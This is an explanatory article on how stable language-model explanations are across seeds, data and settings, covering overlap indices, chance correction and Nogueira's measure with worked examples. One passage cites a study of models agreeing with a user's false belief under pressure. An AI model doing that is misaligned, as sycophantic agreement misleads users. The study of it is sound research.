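# Measuring the stability of attribution and feature-selection explanations for language models

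## What a stable explanation is, and where the question came from

Researchers mostly explain the output of a language model, a neural network trained on text, by picking out the few input words or parts of the network that mattered. The stability of such an explanation is how little this selection changes when someone repeats the procedure under a changed condition, such as another random seed or a fresh sample of data. Stability alone does not show whether the selection is correct.

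In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers to sort sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. Both classifiers in a pair started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same data on the same schedule. They differed only in the random starting values of the newly added top layers. One test sentence calls a film "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" whose shadings work "as coloring rather than substance", and both classifiers judged it positive. Zafar and colleagues then scored every token (a word or piece of a word) by its influence on that judgement and kept the top quarter, six tokens for each classifier. Both lists included "at" and "yarn". The first list also had "movie", "rather", "coloring" and "substance", while the second had "heart", "suspense", and "def" and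 "tly", the two halves of "deftly".

The lists share two tokens out of ten, and one of the two is "at". Someone who saw only the list with "coloring" and "substance" might conclude that the classifier relied on a lukewarm remark at the end of the sentence, but the other list suggests that it relied on praise for the plot. Zafar and colleagues do not give the second classifier's accuracy, but their pairs of classifiers agreed on 93 to 96% of the test sentences in this dataset, so neither classifier appears to be faulty. For another review, which begins "an infectious cultural fable", both classifiers yielded the same five tokens.

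### Tokens, circuits and latents

Those lists are token attributions, which give each input token a score and usually show only the few highest. There are many ways to compute the scores. The film-review lists came from plain gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes when the numbers representing a token change slightly. Integrated gradients average that slope along a path from an uninformative input to the real one; Zafar and colleagues started the path from a text made only of "unknown word" tokens and took 50 steps. A cruder method leaves out one token and records how far the output drops. This fails when either of two words is enough for the prediction, because removing just one changes nothing. SHAP deals with this by removing many different subsets of tokens and crediting each token with its average contribution across them. LIME also hides random subsets, then fits a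 simple linear model to the resulting outputs and uses its coefficients as the scores. Because LIME and the common versions of SHAP draw their subsets at random, two runs on the same model and sentence can differ a little.

A circuit is an explanation in terms of the model's inside. Researchers draw the model as a graph whose nodes are its internal components and whose edges carry the output of one component to another, and they look for a small part of the graph that carries out a given behaviour, such as choosing the verb form that agrees with a noun. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, set out the usual recipe. Take a prompt x and a corrupted twin x′, for instance the same prompt with a plural noun in place of a singular one. Run the model on x, but give one edge e the value it would have carried under x′. The score of the edge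 is the resulting change in the output:

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Here Mₑ is the value on the edge, and Y is a measure of the output, such as the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. The analyst averages S over a set of prompts and applies a selection rule, typically a threshold plus a requirement that the remaining edges connect. The exact calculation takes two passes through the model for every edge and every prompt, so most circuit researchers estimate the scores from gradients, using edge attribution patching or methods derived from it.

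Sparse autoencoders give a different set of parts to choose from. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations, the vectors of numbers passing through its layers, as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an encoder that turns an activation vector into a much longer vector of mostly zeros, and a decoder that rebuilds the original from it, with training reducing the reconstruction error. Latents are appealing because many of them respond to something a person can name, such as percentage signs or adverbs of frequency (both examples from the paper), while single neurons often respond in unrelated contexts. The explanation of an output is then the handful of latents active when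 the model produced it.

### The selection table

These explanations look different on the page but fit one format. Number the items that the procedure could have selected from 1 to d. For each run, write a row of d digits, with 1 for a selected item and 0 for the rest. M runs give a table of M rows and d columns, which is how Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, represent the output of repeated feature selection in statistics. For the film-review sentence, M is 2:

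| Run | at | yarn | movie | rather | coloring | substance | heart | suspense | def | tly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All the other tokens of the sentence have a 0 in both rows. The sum of a row is k, the size of the selected set, here 6. The mean of a column is the selection frequency of that item: 1 for "at" and "yarn", 0.5 for the other eight tokens shown, and 0 elsewhere. When a procedure is stable, these frequencies are near 0 or 1, as Nogueira and colleagues observe. Two rows allow only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, which is too coarse for a good estimate, so careful stability experiments use dozens of runs or more. The other family of measures compares rows. The Jaccard index divides the size of two sets' intersection by the size of their union, which gives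 2/10 here. Kuncheva's index also corrects for the overlap expected from random selection.

For a circuit, the columns are edges, which stay the same as long as the model's architecture does. For SAE latents, the columns stay the same only as long as the dictionary does. Paulo and Belrose point out that shuffling a dictionary's entries doesn't change what it computes, so latent 512 in one SAE has no particular relation to latent 512 in another. To build a table from two dictionaries, researchers must first match their latents by similarity and decide how similar two latents must be to count as the same. The stability figure depends on that decision as much as on the SAEs. Token attributions have a milder version of this problem, because a paraphrase replaces some of the columns.

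### Where the question came from

Biologists ran into unstable feature selection first. Around 2000, microarrays let researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in one tumour sample, and several groups published lists of genes whose activity predicted how breast cancer patients would fare. The lists barely overlapped. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, noted that one list of 456 genes and another of 231 shared 17 genes.

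Differences in patients, chips or statistics could have caused this. To rule them out, Ein-Dor and colleagues used a single dataset, with 96 patients and 5,852 usable genes, and a single method. They ranked the genes by correlation with survival, kept the top 70, and repeated this on random subgroups of 77 patients. Any two subgroups had at least 58 patients in common, but their lists of 70 shared only 33.7 genes on average. When they drew the patients with replacement (the bootstrap), which comes closer to recruiting a new group, the overlap fell to 12.2. Two lists of 70 drawn at random from 5,852 genes would share less than one gene on average, so the method was picking up a real signal, but the list it produced was far from unique.

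At a false discovery rate of 10%, 1,234 genes correlated with survival. Their correlations lay between about 0.3 and 0.5, and sampling noise in a group of 77 patients was about 0.1, enough to change which genes ranked highest from one group to the next. Genes ranked 71 to 140 predicted outcome as well as the top 70 did, and so did six further blocks of 70, one of them as far down as ranks 701 to 770. Ein-Dor and colleagues concluded that researchers should not treat the 70 genes as the main candidates for anti-cancer drugs.

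More data would help, but slowly. In *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006) calculated that it would take several thousand patients for two breast cancer gene lists to typically overlap by 50%. The same year, in *Reliable gene signatures for microarray classification*, Davis and colleagues ran every combination of gene-selection and classification method on random samples of the data and looked for signatures that recurred. Good prediction alone turned out to be weak support for a list. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, only 18 of 47 published signatures had a stronger association with outcome than the best 5% of random gene sets.

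*Stability of feature selection algorithms* (Kalousis, Prados and Hilario, 2007) gives the general definition. The stability of a selection algorithm is the robustness of its "feature preferences" to changes in the training set when the underlying distribution stays the same. Earlier work on stability had compared the predictions of classifiers trained on different samples. Kalousis and colleagues saw that this would miss differences in the selected features, because when features are redundant, quite different selections can lead to the same predictions. Zafar and colleagues suspect that text has similar redundancy, since several words in a review may each express praise.

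Kalousis and colleagues distinguish three forms of preference: a weight for every feature, a ranking of the features, or a subset. They compared weights with Pearson's correlation, rankings with Spearman's, and subsets with a measure of overlap equivalent to the Jaccard index, averaging each over all pairs of runs. Weights can always be turned into a ranking, and a ranking into a subset by cutting it off somewhere, but these conversions can't be reversed. The choice of form affects the score a good deal. On a colon cancer dataset with 2,000 genes, the same selector scored 0.76 on weights, 0.11 on rankings and 0.49 on subsets of the top ten. The ranking score counts the many genes far down the list, which nobody was going to use, as much as the few at the top. Token attributions and edge scores also start out as weights. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees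 for Feature Attributions* that attribution scores are commonly cut to a 0/1 list of the top k, and that list is what goes into the table.

### What can change between runs

Kalousis and colleagues defined stability in terms of changes to the training data alone. Nogueira and colleagues widened the definition to include the selector's own randomness. Even more can vary with language models, so a stability figure means little unless readers know what was held fixed across the runs.

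The model itself can change, as in the film-review example. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 models per dataset that differed only in the seed, which set the order of the training texts, the neurons switched off during training and the starting values of the classification layer. They kept a subset whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and compared explanations only on texts to which all those models gave the same label. Bogaert and colleagues had used the same filter in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024). The accuracies of the best 100 of their 200 models ranged from 95.4 to 96.6%, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.32), but the explanations still varied.

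The explanation method is often not at fault for this. A gradient depends only on the function a network computes, so two networks that computed exactly the same function of the same token representations would have identical gradients. Zafar and colleagues treat their paired classifiers as almost "functionally equivalent" and expect equal attributions from them, but different gradients mean that the classifiers behave differently near the sentence, even though they agree on its label. Varying the model's seed therefore tests whether an explanation holds for the task and training data in general or only for one trained copy. A low figure may not matter to someone who wants to understand only the copy in use.

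The other variations leave the model unchanged, which makes instability harder to excuse. Researchers can reword the input to see whether an explanation applies to a behaviour in general or only to one phrasing of it. They can also change the data they use to probe the model. Méloux and colleagues do this for circuits by drawing 100 bootstrap samples from a set of prompts and rerunning the whole search on each. This is the gene-list experiment with prompts in place of patients, and it tests whether the prompt set was large enough. Drawing a new set of prompts from the same generator is a harder test, because it also shows whether the circuit carries over to examples the search never used.

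SAEs can be trained with different random seeds on the same model and data. Paulo and Belrose found that two such SAEs, each with 131,000 latents and trained on one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, had only about 30% of their latents in common. This raises the question of whether the activations have one natural set of parts, as some SAE users had hoped, or many usable sets. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) study this question for individual latents by estimating the probability that a similar latent reappears in an independently trained SAE. This estimate is a column mean in the selection table.

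That leaves the analyst's settings, which in circuit discovery include the choice of mean or median for averaging edge scores, the kind of corrupted input, the approximation used in place of exact patching, and the threshold for keeping an edge. None of these is a fact about the model. If the circuit changes with them, two competent analysts could publish different circuits for the same behaviour without either making an error.

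### Faithfulness, and another use of the word

Stability is a relation among explanations, while faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model does. Researchers usually test faithfulness by intervening. Méloux and colleagues measure the share of prompts on which a circuit, run on its own, gives a different answer from the full model. Zafar and colleagues mask tokens in order of attribution, highest first, until the predicted label flips, and record the percentage masked.

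A procedure that always picked the first six tokens of a sentence would be perfectly stable and explain nothing. Among real methods, too, a more faithful one can be less stable. With BERT, a widely used pretrained model, on long film reviews, masking tokens in SHAP's order flipped the label after 10% of the tokens on average, against 46% for plain gradients and 58% for a random order. By this test SHAP is far more faithful, yet its top quarters overlapped slightly less across two seeds than those of the gradients, with a Jaccard index of 0.68 against 0.72. Runs can also disagree when every one of them is faithful. Méloux and colleagues stress that several incompatible circuits may satisfy the usual criteria equally well, in which case low stability is a sign that the evidence does not single out one circuit. Plausibility, the extent to which an explanation convinces a human reader, is a separate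 property, and both film-review lists might be plausible.

Some recent work uses "stability" in a different sense. Jin and colleagues start from a single explanation, a set of input features that suffices for the model's prediction when everything else is hidden, and test whether the prediction changes when more features are revealed. In their example, LIME picks out parts of a photograph from which an image classifier recognises a loggerhead sea turtle, but revealing three more parts changes the prediction to coral reef. An explanation is "hard stable" at radius r if adding up to r features never changes the prediction. Soft stability is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the added features are chosen uniformly at random from all sets of up to r features.

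Estimating the rate to within ε of its true value with probability 1 − δ takes ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) random additions, so about 150 are enough for an error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence, whatever the size of the input. The calculation uses only one row of the selection table, from one run of the explanation method, so it cannot show whether a second run would have picked the same features. Rows that largely agree can also differ in soft stability. Jin and colleagues show a picture for which LIME and SHAP select largely the same regions, but the two selections have very different stability rates.

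## Overlap between two sets, and how much of it is chance

Most stability scores for explanations are based on comparing two rows of the selection table. Let k₁ and k₂ be the sizes of the two selected sets, and r the number of items they share. A larger r makes the procedure look more stable, but r means little unless it is compared with k₁ and k₂. The several ways of making this comparison can give very different scores for the same two sets.

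### Four indices

In this notation, the Jaccard index, which many papers call intersection over union, and the Dice index, which divides r by the average size of the two sets, are:

J = r / (k₁ + k₂ − r)

D = 2r / (k₁ + k₂)

Dividing the top and bottom of the Jaccard formula by the average size of the two sets gives J = D/(2 − D), where D is the Dice index. Each index can therefore be computed from the other, and both rank pairs of sets in the same order. Dice is larger except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. A Dice index of 0.60 is equivalent to a Jaccard index of 0.43, so readers need to convert before comparing papers that use different indices. The conversion is exact for a single pair of sets but approximate for an average over many pairs, because J is not a linear function of D.

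Shi, Tong and colleagues (2005), in *Cross-platform comparability of microarray technology*, used the percentage of overlapping genes (POG), which is the number of shared genes, r, divided by the length of a list. POG equals the Dice index when the lists have the same length, but otherwise depends on which list's length is the denominator. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a paper on how language models do arithmetic and check it, reports the Jaccard index and a version that divides by the size of the smaller circuit, which gives a score of 1 whenever the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one.

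The relative Hamming index also counts the items that both runs left out. It is the share of columns in which the two rows have the same digit:

H = 1 − (k₁ + k₂ − 2r) / d

The two film-review lists in the previous section had six tokens each and shared two. Each list held the top quarter of the sentence's tokens, so the sentence has about 24. The Jaccard index is 0.20, Dice and POG are 0.33, and Hamming similarity is 0.67. Hamming is so high because it counts the 14 tokens in neither list as agreements.

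### What two random sets share

Suppose both runs pick k items blindly from a universe of d. Hold the first set fixed. Each item in the second set has a probability of k/d of also being in the first, and there are k such items, so the expected overlap is k × k/d = k²/d. The full distribution of r is the hypergeometric, the same one that gives the number of black balls in a handful drawn from an urn without replacement:

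P(r) = C(k, r) · C(d − k, k − r) / C(d, k)

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. For the film review, two random selections would share k²/d = 36/24 = 1.5 tokens on average, and the two classifiers' lists shared two.

Substituting k²/d for r in the Jaccard formula gives its approximate chance level, k/(2d − k). The true average is slightly higher because the Jaccard index rises more steeply as r grows. With three items out of ten, the approximation gives 0.18 and the exact sum over the hypergeometric distribution gives 0.20. Nogueira and colleagues derive the other chance levels, which are exact: k/d for Dice and POG, and 1 − 2(k/d)(1 − k/d) for Hamming.

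| Share of items selected (k/d) | Jaccard (approx.) | Dice and POG | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Zafar and colleagues report the Jaccard index for the top quarter of tokens, where two random selections would score about 0.14 on average. A Jaccard index of 0.50 is strong agreement between two selections of 1% but fairly weak agreement between two selections of 50%, where chance alone gives 0.33. The Hamming index is close to useless for sparse explanations, since two random selections of 1% score 0.98.

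### Kuncheva's correction

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007), was studying sequential forward selection, a procedure that starts with no features and adds whichever one most improves a classifier. The estimate of improvement depends on how the data happen to be split, so repeated runs add features in different orders. Kuncheva wanted an index for two sets of equal size with three properties. It should rise with r, its limits should not depend on k or d, and it should have a constant value for sets drawn independently at random. The index measures how far the overlap exceeds its expected value, as a fraction of the most it could exceed it by:

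I = (r − k²/d) / (k − k²/d)

Identical sets score 1, and random sets score 0 on average. Negative values mean less overlap than expected by chance. The minimum is −1, which occurs when each set contains half the universe and the two sets share no elements. The formula is undefined when k is 0 or d, so Kuncheva sets the index to 0 in those cases.

In Kuncheva's worked example, two runs put ten features in these orders:

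- Run 1: 9, 7, 2, 1, 3, 10, 8, 4, 5, 6
- Run 2: 3, 7, 9, 10, 2, 4, 8, 6, 1, 5

The two runs share features 7 and 9 among their first three. The overlap expected by chance is 9/10, so Kuncheva's index is (2 − 0.9)/(3 − 0.9) = 11/21, or about 0.52. Jaccard gives 0.50 and Hamming 0.80. The correction for chance seems to matter more when the sets contain the first nine features. Run 1 leaves out feature 6 and run 2 leaves out feature 5, so the sets share eight features, the fewest that two sets of nine out of ten can share. Jaccard and Hamming both give 0.80, but Kuncheva's index is −0.11.

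Kuncheva also generated ten random orderings of ten features and, for every set size from one to nine, averaged each index over all pairs of sets. The corrected index stayed near zero at every size. Jaccard rose steadily with set size, while Hamming was high for small and large sets and lower in between. Nogueira and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100 random sets and added Dice and POG, both of which also rose with set size.

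On real data, the index rises when feature selection is less noisy. One of Kuncheva's datasets is for spam detection and describes emails by 57 features, mostly word and character frequencies. Judging each candidate set on 100 random splits of the data instead of 10 made the selections more stable, and with 100 splits all ten runs chose the frequency of the dollar sign first. Kuncheva also compared two ways to settle on a final list across ten datasets. Combining the rankings from all runs tended to work better than keeping the best single run when the index was at least 0.5, and worse when it was lower. Eight of the ten datasets fitted this pattern, which Kuncheva treats as exploratory.

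For sets of equal size, the index has a simpler form. Write p for k/d, the share of items selected. Then

I = (D − p) / (1 − p)

Kuncheva's index is the Dice index rescaled so that its chance level is zero. The film-review lists, with D = 0.33 and p = 0.25, score only 0.11 on it. Rescaling POG or Hamming in the same way gives the same number, which removes much of the disagreement between them. Rescaling Jaccard gives a different number, because Jaccard is not a linear function of r. In the example with three features, a chance-corrected Jaccard index would be 0.37, while Kuncheva's is 0.52. Nogueira's measure extends the correction to sets of different sizes.

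### What belongs in the universe

This correction has the drawback of making the score depend on d. Two lists of five items that share three have a Jaccard index of 0.43 for any d, but their Kuncheva index is 0.20 if the lists came from 10 items and about 0.60 if they came from 1,000. As d grows, p goes to zero and Kuncheva's index approaches plain Dice. Adding items that no run would select therefore raises the score even though the lists stay the same.

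Shi and colleagues encountered this problem when they reanalysed a comparison of three commercial microarray systems. They took the 50 genes with the largest rise in activity and the 50 with the largest fall, and counted a gene as shared only if it moved in the same direction in both lists. Two random lists agree on direction half the time, so the POG expected by chance is p/2. On one system, repeat measurements of the same samples had an average POG of 13% when the universe was all 2,009 genes. POG rose to 51% after Shi and colleagues removed the genes with the weakest signals, whose readings were probably noise. The chance level also rose, from 2.49% to 9.31%, because the lists still held 100 genes but the universe had shrunk to 537. Rescaling both POG figures in Kuncheva's way gives 0.11 before the filter and 0.46 after it, so most of the improvement was not due to chance.

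For a language model, d is seldom as obvious as the number of genes on a chip, because some tokens may not belong in the count. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes attribution scores that leave out "skip tokens", such as punctuation and formatting markers, to reduce noise. Suppose a text has 40 tokens, ten of them punctuation marks, and two runs each select ten tokens and share six. With all 40 tokens counted, Kuncheva's index is 0.47. If neither list contains any punctuation, leaving it out reduces d to 30 and the index to 0.40. If the only punctuation in either list is four of the six shared tokens, leaving it out gives two lists of six that share two, and the index drops to 0.17. In that case, most of the apparent stability came from both runs selecting the same punctuation marks. The same choice arises for the fixed tokens that wrap every prompt to a chat model.

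With sparse autoencoders, the choice of universe can reverse the conclusion. Two attribution methods might each list the 20 most important latents for a prompt, with eight in common. If the universe is a dictionary of 131,000 latents, the index is 0.40. But most latents are inactive on any given prompt, and some may never fire. If both methods choose only among active latents, and 200 are active on this prompt, the index is 0.33. If only 40 are active, two random selections would share ten on average, and the index is −0.20.

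In circuit discovery, researchers must decide whether an edge at one token position is the same item as that edge at another. *The Validation Gap* keeps positions separate and computes the overlap at each one. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which traces circuits in models that grade text, ignores position. An edge that matters at the fifth token in one run and at the ninth in another counts as a match only if position is ignored. Keeping positions separate also expands the universe of candidate edges to include many that cannot matter. Most language models process tokens from left to right, so if a prompt and its corrupted version first differ at the eighth token, every edge at the first seven positions carries the same value in both. Swapping in an identical value changes nothing, so the edge scores exactly zero and no sensible selection rule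 would keep it.

A reasonable rule is to include in the universe every item the procedure could have selected, even if it never did, and leave out the rest. If an analyst kept only the items found in at least one of the two lists, the index would be D − 1, which is never above zero, however well the lists agree. If a paper states k and d next to each overlap figure, readers can redo the correction with a universe of their own.

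### When some items are favoured whatever the input

Even with the right universe, Kuncheva's zero point assumes that every set of a given size is equally likely, which Nogueira and colleagues call the null model of feature selection. Real procedures often select some items more than others. If a procedure selects item i with probability qᵢ regardless of the input, two independent runs share Σqᵢ² items on average. Because the probabilities add up to k, this sum is smallest when they are all equal, where it is k²/d. The uniform model therefore gives the lowest possible chance overlap, and unequal probabilities raise it.

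The difference can be very large for circuits. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. They treated each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) and each MLP block (one that processes each token position separately) as an item. Google's Gemma 2 2B has 234 such components, of which only 26 are MLP blocks. With one common scoring method, a gradient-based form of edge attribution patching, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma models. If a procedure picked 23 of the 26 MLP blocks at random, regardless of the task, two of its circuits would share about 20 components, compared with about two under the uniform model. Their Kuncheva index would be 0.87.

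Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, studied the same problem for clusterings, which divide data points into groups. Researchers usually correct clustering comparisons with the same formula, (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected). To get the expected value, they shuffle points among clusters while keeping the number and sizes of the clusters fixed, although K-means, the most common clustering method, fixes only the number. Gates and Ahn derived the correction for other random models and found that the choice of model could change which pairs of clusterings came out as most similar. They warn that a random model can be "too random", producing cases unlike anything in the actual problem, or "not random enough", building the features of interest into every random case. The uniform model is too random for the Gemma circuits because it would put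 two or three MLP blocks among the 23 components, while the real circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks.

One fix is to randomise only within groups of similar items. To test whether a circuit matters, Li and Subramani compare the damage from removing it with the damage from removing a random set that has the same number of heads and MLP blocks. The same matching works for overlap if k²/d is calculated separately for each type of component and the results are added. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, shuffles attention heads only within their own layer. Another fix is to exclude the items that nearly every set includes. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) reports that every circuit it examined included all the MLPs. When the overlaps were recomputed without the components and edges common to all circuits,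 the same circuits still overlapped most.

These corrections require the analyst to know what the procedure favours. An analyst who doesn't know this can instead run the same procedure on unrelated inputs or tasks, measure how much the resulting explanations overlap, and use that figure as the expected value in the formula.

Pandey's comparison of two tasks shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. In one task, a user states a false belief and the model is under pressure to agree; in the other, the model is given a true or false statement with no user involved. Pandey scored every attention head on each task and kept the top K of N heads, with K close to √N so that the chance overlap K²/N is about one head. In Gemma 2 2B, with 208 heads and K = 15, the tasks shared 13 heads. But tasks with no bearing on truth, such as sentiment and topic, still overlapped at four to seven times the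 chance level. Using that range as the baseline lowers the corrected index from 0.86 to between 0.73 and 0.81, so this result holds up, though a weaker one might not. When Pandey removed the judgement of correctness from the comparison task, the overlap fell to five heads. An overlap that large has a probability of about 1 in 500 if heads are chosen uniformly at random, so anyone relying on a significance test would conclude that the tasks share a mechanism, even though five heads is within the range found for tasks unrelated to truth.

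Ratios such as "seven times chance" can also mislead when models differ in size, because the largest possible ratio here is about √N, which is higher for larger models. Pandey reports ratios of about 25 for both Qwen3-8B, where two tasks shared 25 of 34 heads, and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, where they shared only 26 of 72. The corrected index reflects this difference in overlap, at 0.73 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama.

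For Li and Subramani's circuits, the empirical floor is far higher. They built each task's circuit from the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of its 1,000 examples. At most a fifth of all components can meet that condition, so the Jaccard index expected by chance under the uniform model is at most about 0.11. The circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. If two runs on the same task gave 0.70, the corrected value would be at least 0.66 under the uniform model but only 0.32 with the other tasks as the baseline. Circuits made of single neurons overlapped only between closely related tasks, so the tendency to select the same parts regardless of task depends on the size of the parts.

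A baseline must differ from the comparison of interest only in the input. Li and Subramani also compared two scoring methods on the same task and found a Jaccard index of 0.23, well below the 0.56 for one method on two different tasks. This doesn't show that the methods agree less than chance, because each method tends to select its own components whatever the task. The proper baseline for the 0.23 is the overlap between one method's circuit for one task and the other method's circuit for another task.

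Genomics has a close parallel. In *Predictability of human differential gene expression*, Crow, Lim and colleagues (2019) observed that researchers seldom check whether their gene lists are specific to the question they asked. According to *Differential Expression Enrichment Tool (DEET)*, which builds on that work, Crow and colleagues used 635 comparisons between groups of human samples to rank genes by how often their activity differs. Genes related to sex, inflammation and the material between cells turned up often across comparisons. Two gene lists for the same disease may therefore share such genes even if neither list reveals anything about the disease.

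The empirical baseline can also remove genuine overlap. In Li and Subramani's experiments, disabling a task's component-level circuit usually did more damage than disabling a matched random set, which suggests that the model relies on those components. But it relied on them nearly as much for every task. With the gradient-based scores, disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points less than disabling the task's own. This shared overlap can count as genuine if the goal is to find which parts the model needs, and a null model matched by component type is then enough. It should be subtracted if the goal is to explain how the model does one task in particular. The choice of unrelated tasks also matters, because some tasks that look different share a mechanism. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* finds much the same components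 behind several grading tasks, so using one of them as the baseline for another would subtract the mechanism that the paper set out to find.

Token attributions are harder to treat this way because two unrelated sentences have no columns in common, but researchers can still simulate a uniform baseline. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) compares the words that matter for a model's next-word prediction with those that matter for predicting a reader's brain activity from the model. For each brain scan and each cut-off, it draws 100 pairs of random word sets of the same sizes as the real ones and averages their Jaccard indices. Both the real and the random overlap rose steadily as the cut-off let in more words, and at most cut-offs the real overlap was only 1.5 to 2 times the random one. This simulation handles sets of unequal size without a formula,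 but it still treats every word as equally likely to be selected. If both kinds of attribution favour the most recent words, that shared preference explains some of the remaining excess. For a stricter baseline, researchers could measure how often each method selects a word at a given position or of a given type across many other texts, then draw the random sets with those probabilities.

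## Sets of different sizes, and confidence intervals for stability

Kuncheva's index compares sets of the same size, but many explanation methods return sets of varying size. A circuit search that keeps every edge above a threshold may return 40 edges for one sample of prompts and 90 for the next. In many SAEs, the number of active latents changes from prompt to prompt. Statisticians have the same problem with the lasso, a regression method that selects features by setting the coefficients of the others to exactly zero.

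The Jaccard index can compare sets of different sizes, but the size difference limits how high it can go. The intersection is at most as large as the smaller set, and the union is at least as large as the larger set, so the index is at most the smaller size divided by the larger. If one run returns three edges and another returns the same three plus nine more, their index is 3/12 = 0.25, the highest possible for those sizes. Two sets of 12 edges that share only five score slightly higher, at 5/19 ≈ 0.26, although each lacks seven edges that the other includes. A low index can therefore mean that two runs picked different items, or only that one run picked more.

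### Five properties and fifteen measures

Statisticians have proposed many alternatives. Nogueira and colleagues found 15 stability measures in the literature up to early 2018, and one software package offered seven of them with no advice on which to use. With so many available, researchers may drift towards whichever makes their method look most stable. To compare the measures, Nogueira and colleagues set out five properties that a good one should have:

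- **Fully defined.** The measure gives a value for any collection of sets, including sets of different sizes.
- **Strict monotonicity.** The measure falls when the selection variances rise. An item's selection variance is the variance of its column in the selection table, which is zero if every run or no run selects the item and largest if half the runs do.
- **Bounds.** The highest and lowest values do not depend on the size of the universe or of the selected sets.
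- **Maximum.** The measure reaches its highest value if all the sets are identical, and only then.
- **Correction for chance.** The expected value is constant when each run picks its items blindly.

None of the 15 measures has all five. In the table below, nPOG is POG corrected for chance, the Ochiai index divides the overlap by √(k₁k₂), and CWrel stands for relative weighted consistency. Most of the others are named after the first author who proposed them.

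| Measure | Missing properties |
|---|---|
| Hamming, Jaccard, Dice, Ochiai, POG | correction for chance |
| Kuncheva | fully defined |
| Lustgarten | maximum |
| nPOG | bounds |
| Wald | bounds, maximum |
| CWrel | maximum, correction for chance |
| Lausser | fully defined, correction for chance |
| Guzmán | fully defined, strict monotonicity |
| Goh, Davis | strict monotonicity, maximum, correction for chance |
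| Křížek | all except maximum |

Kuncheva's index is hard to extend to sets of different sizes, as the failures of Wald's and Lustgarten's measures show. Both measures start from the observed overlap minus the overlap expected by chance, which is k₁k₂/d for sets of sizes k₁ and k₂. Wald's measure divides this difference by the largest value it could have for those sizes. The nested sets of three and 12 edges then score 1, as if they were identical, while a set of one item and a set of all the other items score 1 − d, which is −99 when there are 100 items. Lustgarten's measure divides by the range of possible overlaps instead, which keeps the score within bounds but lowers it for identical sets. With ten items, two runs that select the same five score only 0.5, and two runs that select the same one score 0.9.

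Křížek's measure has another flaw, because it treats each set as a whole and ignores partial overlap. For example, four runs that return {1, 2}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {3, 4} get the same score as four runs that return {1, 3}, {1, 3}, {3, 4} and {3, 4}, even though item 3 appears in every set of the second group.

### Nogueira's measure

Nogueira and colleagues built a measure, Φ, to satisfy all five properties. It rests on a link between overlap and variance. Suppose a share p of the M runs select a certain item, which makes Mp runs. The item is then common to Mp(Mp − 1)/2 pairs of runs, out of M(M − 1)/2 pairs in all. As a share of the pairs, that is

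p(Mp − 1)/(M − 1) = p − s², where s² = M/(M − 1) · p(1 − p)

Here s² is the usual sample variance of the item's column. Adding up the left side over all items gives r̄, the average number of items that two runs share. The selection frequencies p add up to k̄, the average set size, so

r̄ = k̄ − Σs²

For a given average size, then, a higher average overlap always means a lower total variance. If the runs chose blindly, each item would have a selection probability of about k̄/d and a variance of (k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d). Φ divides the observed mean variance by this value and subtracts the result from 1:

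Φ = 1 − [(1/d) Σs²] / [(k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d)]

As an example, suppose four runs of a circuit search choose from ten edges, A to J:

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F to J | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Frequency | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | mean 3 |
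| Variance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | sum 1 |

The average overlap is 3 − 1 = 2 edges, and counting over the six pairs gives the same result. The mean variance is 1/10 = 0.10, compared with 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for random selection, so Φ = 1 − 0.10/0.21 = 0.52. The average Jaccard index happens to be similar, at 0.51.

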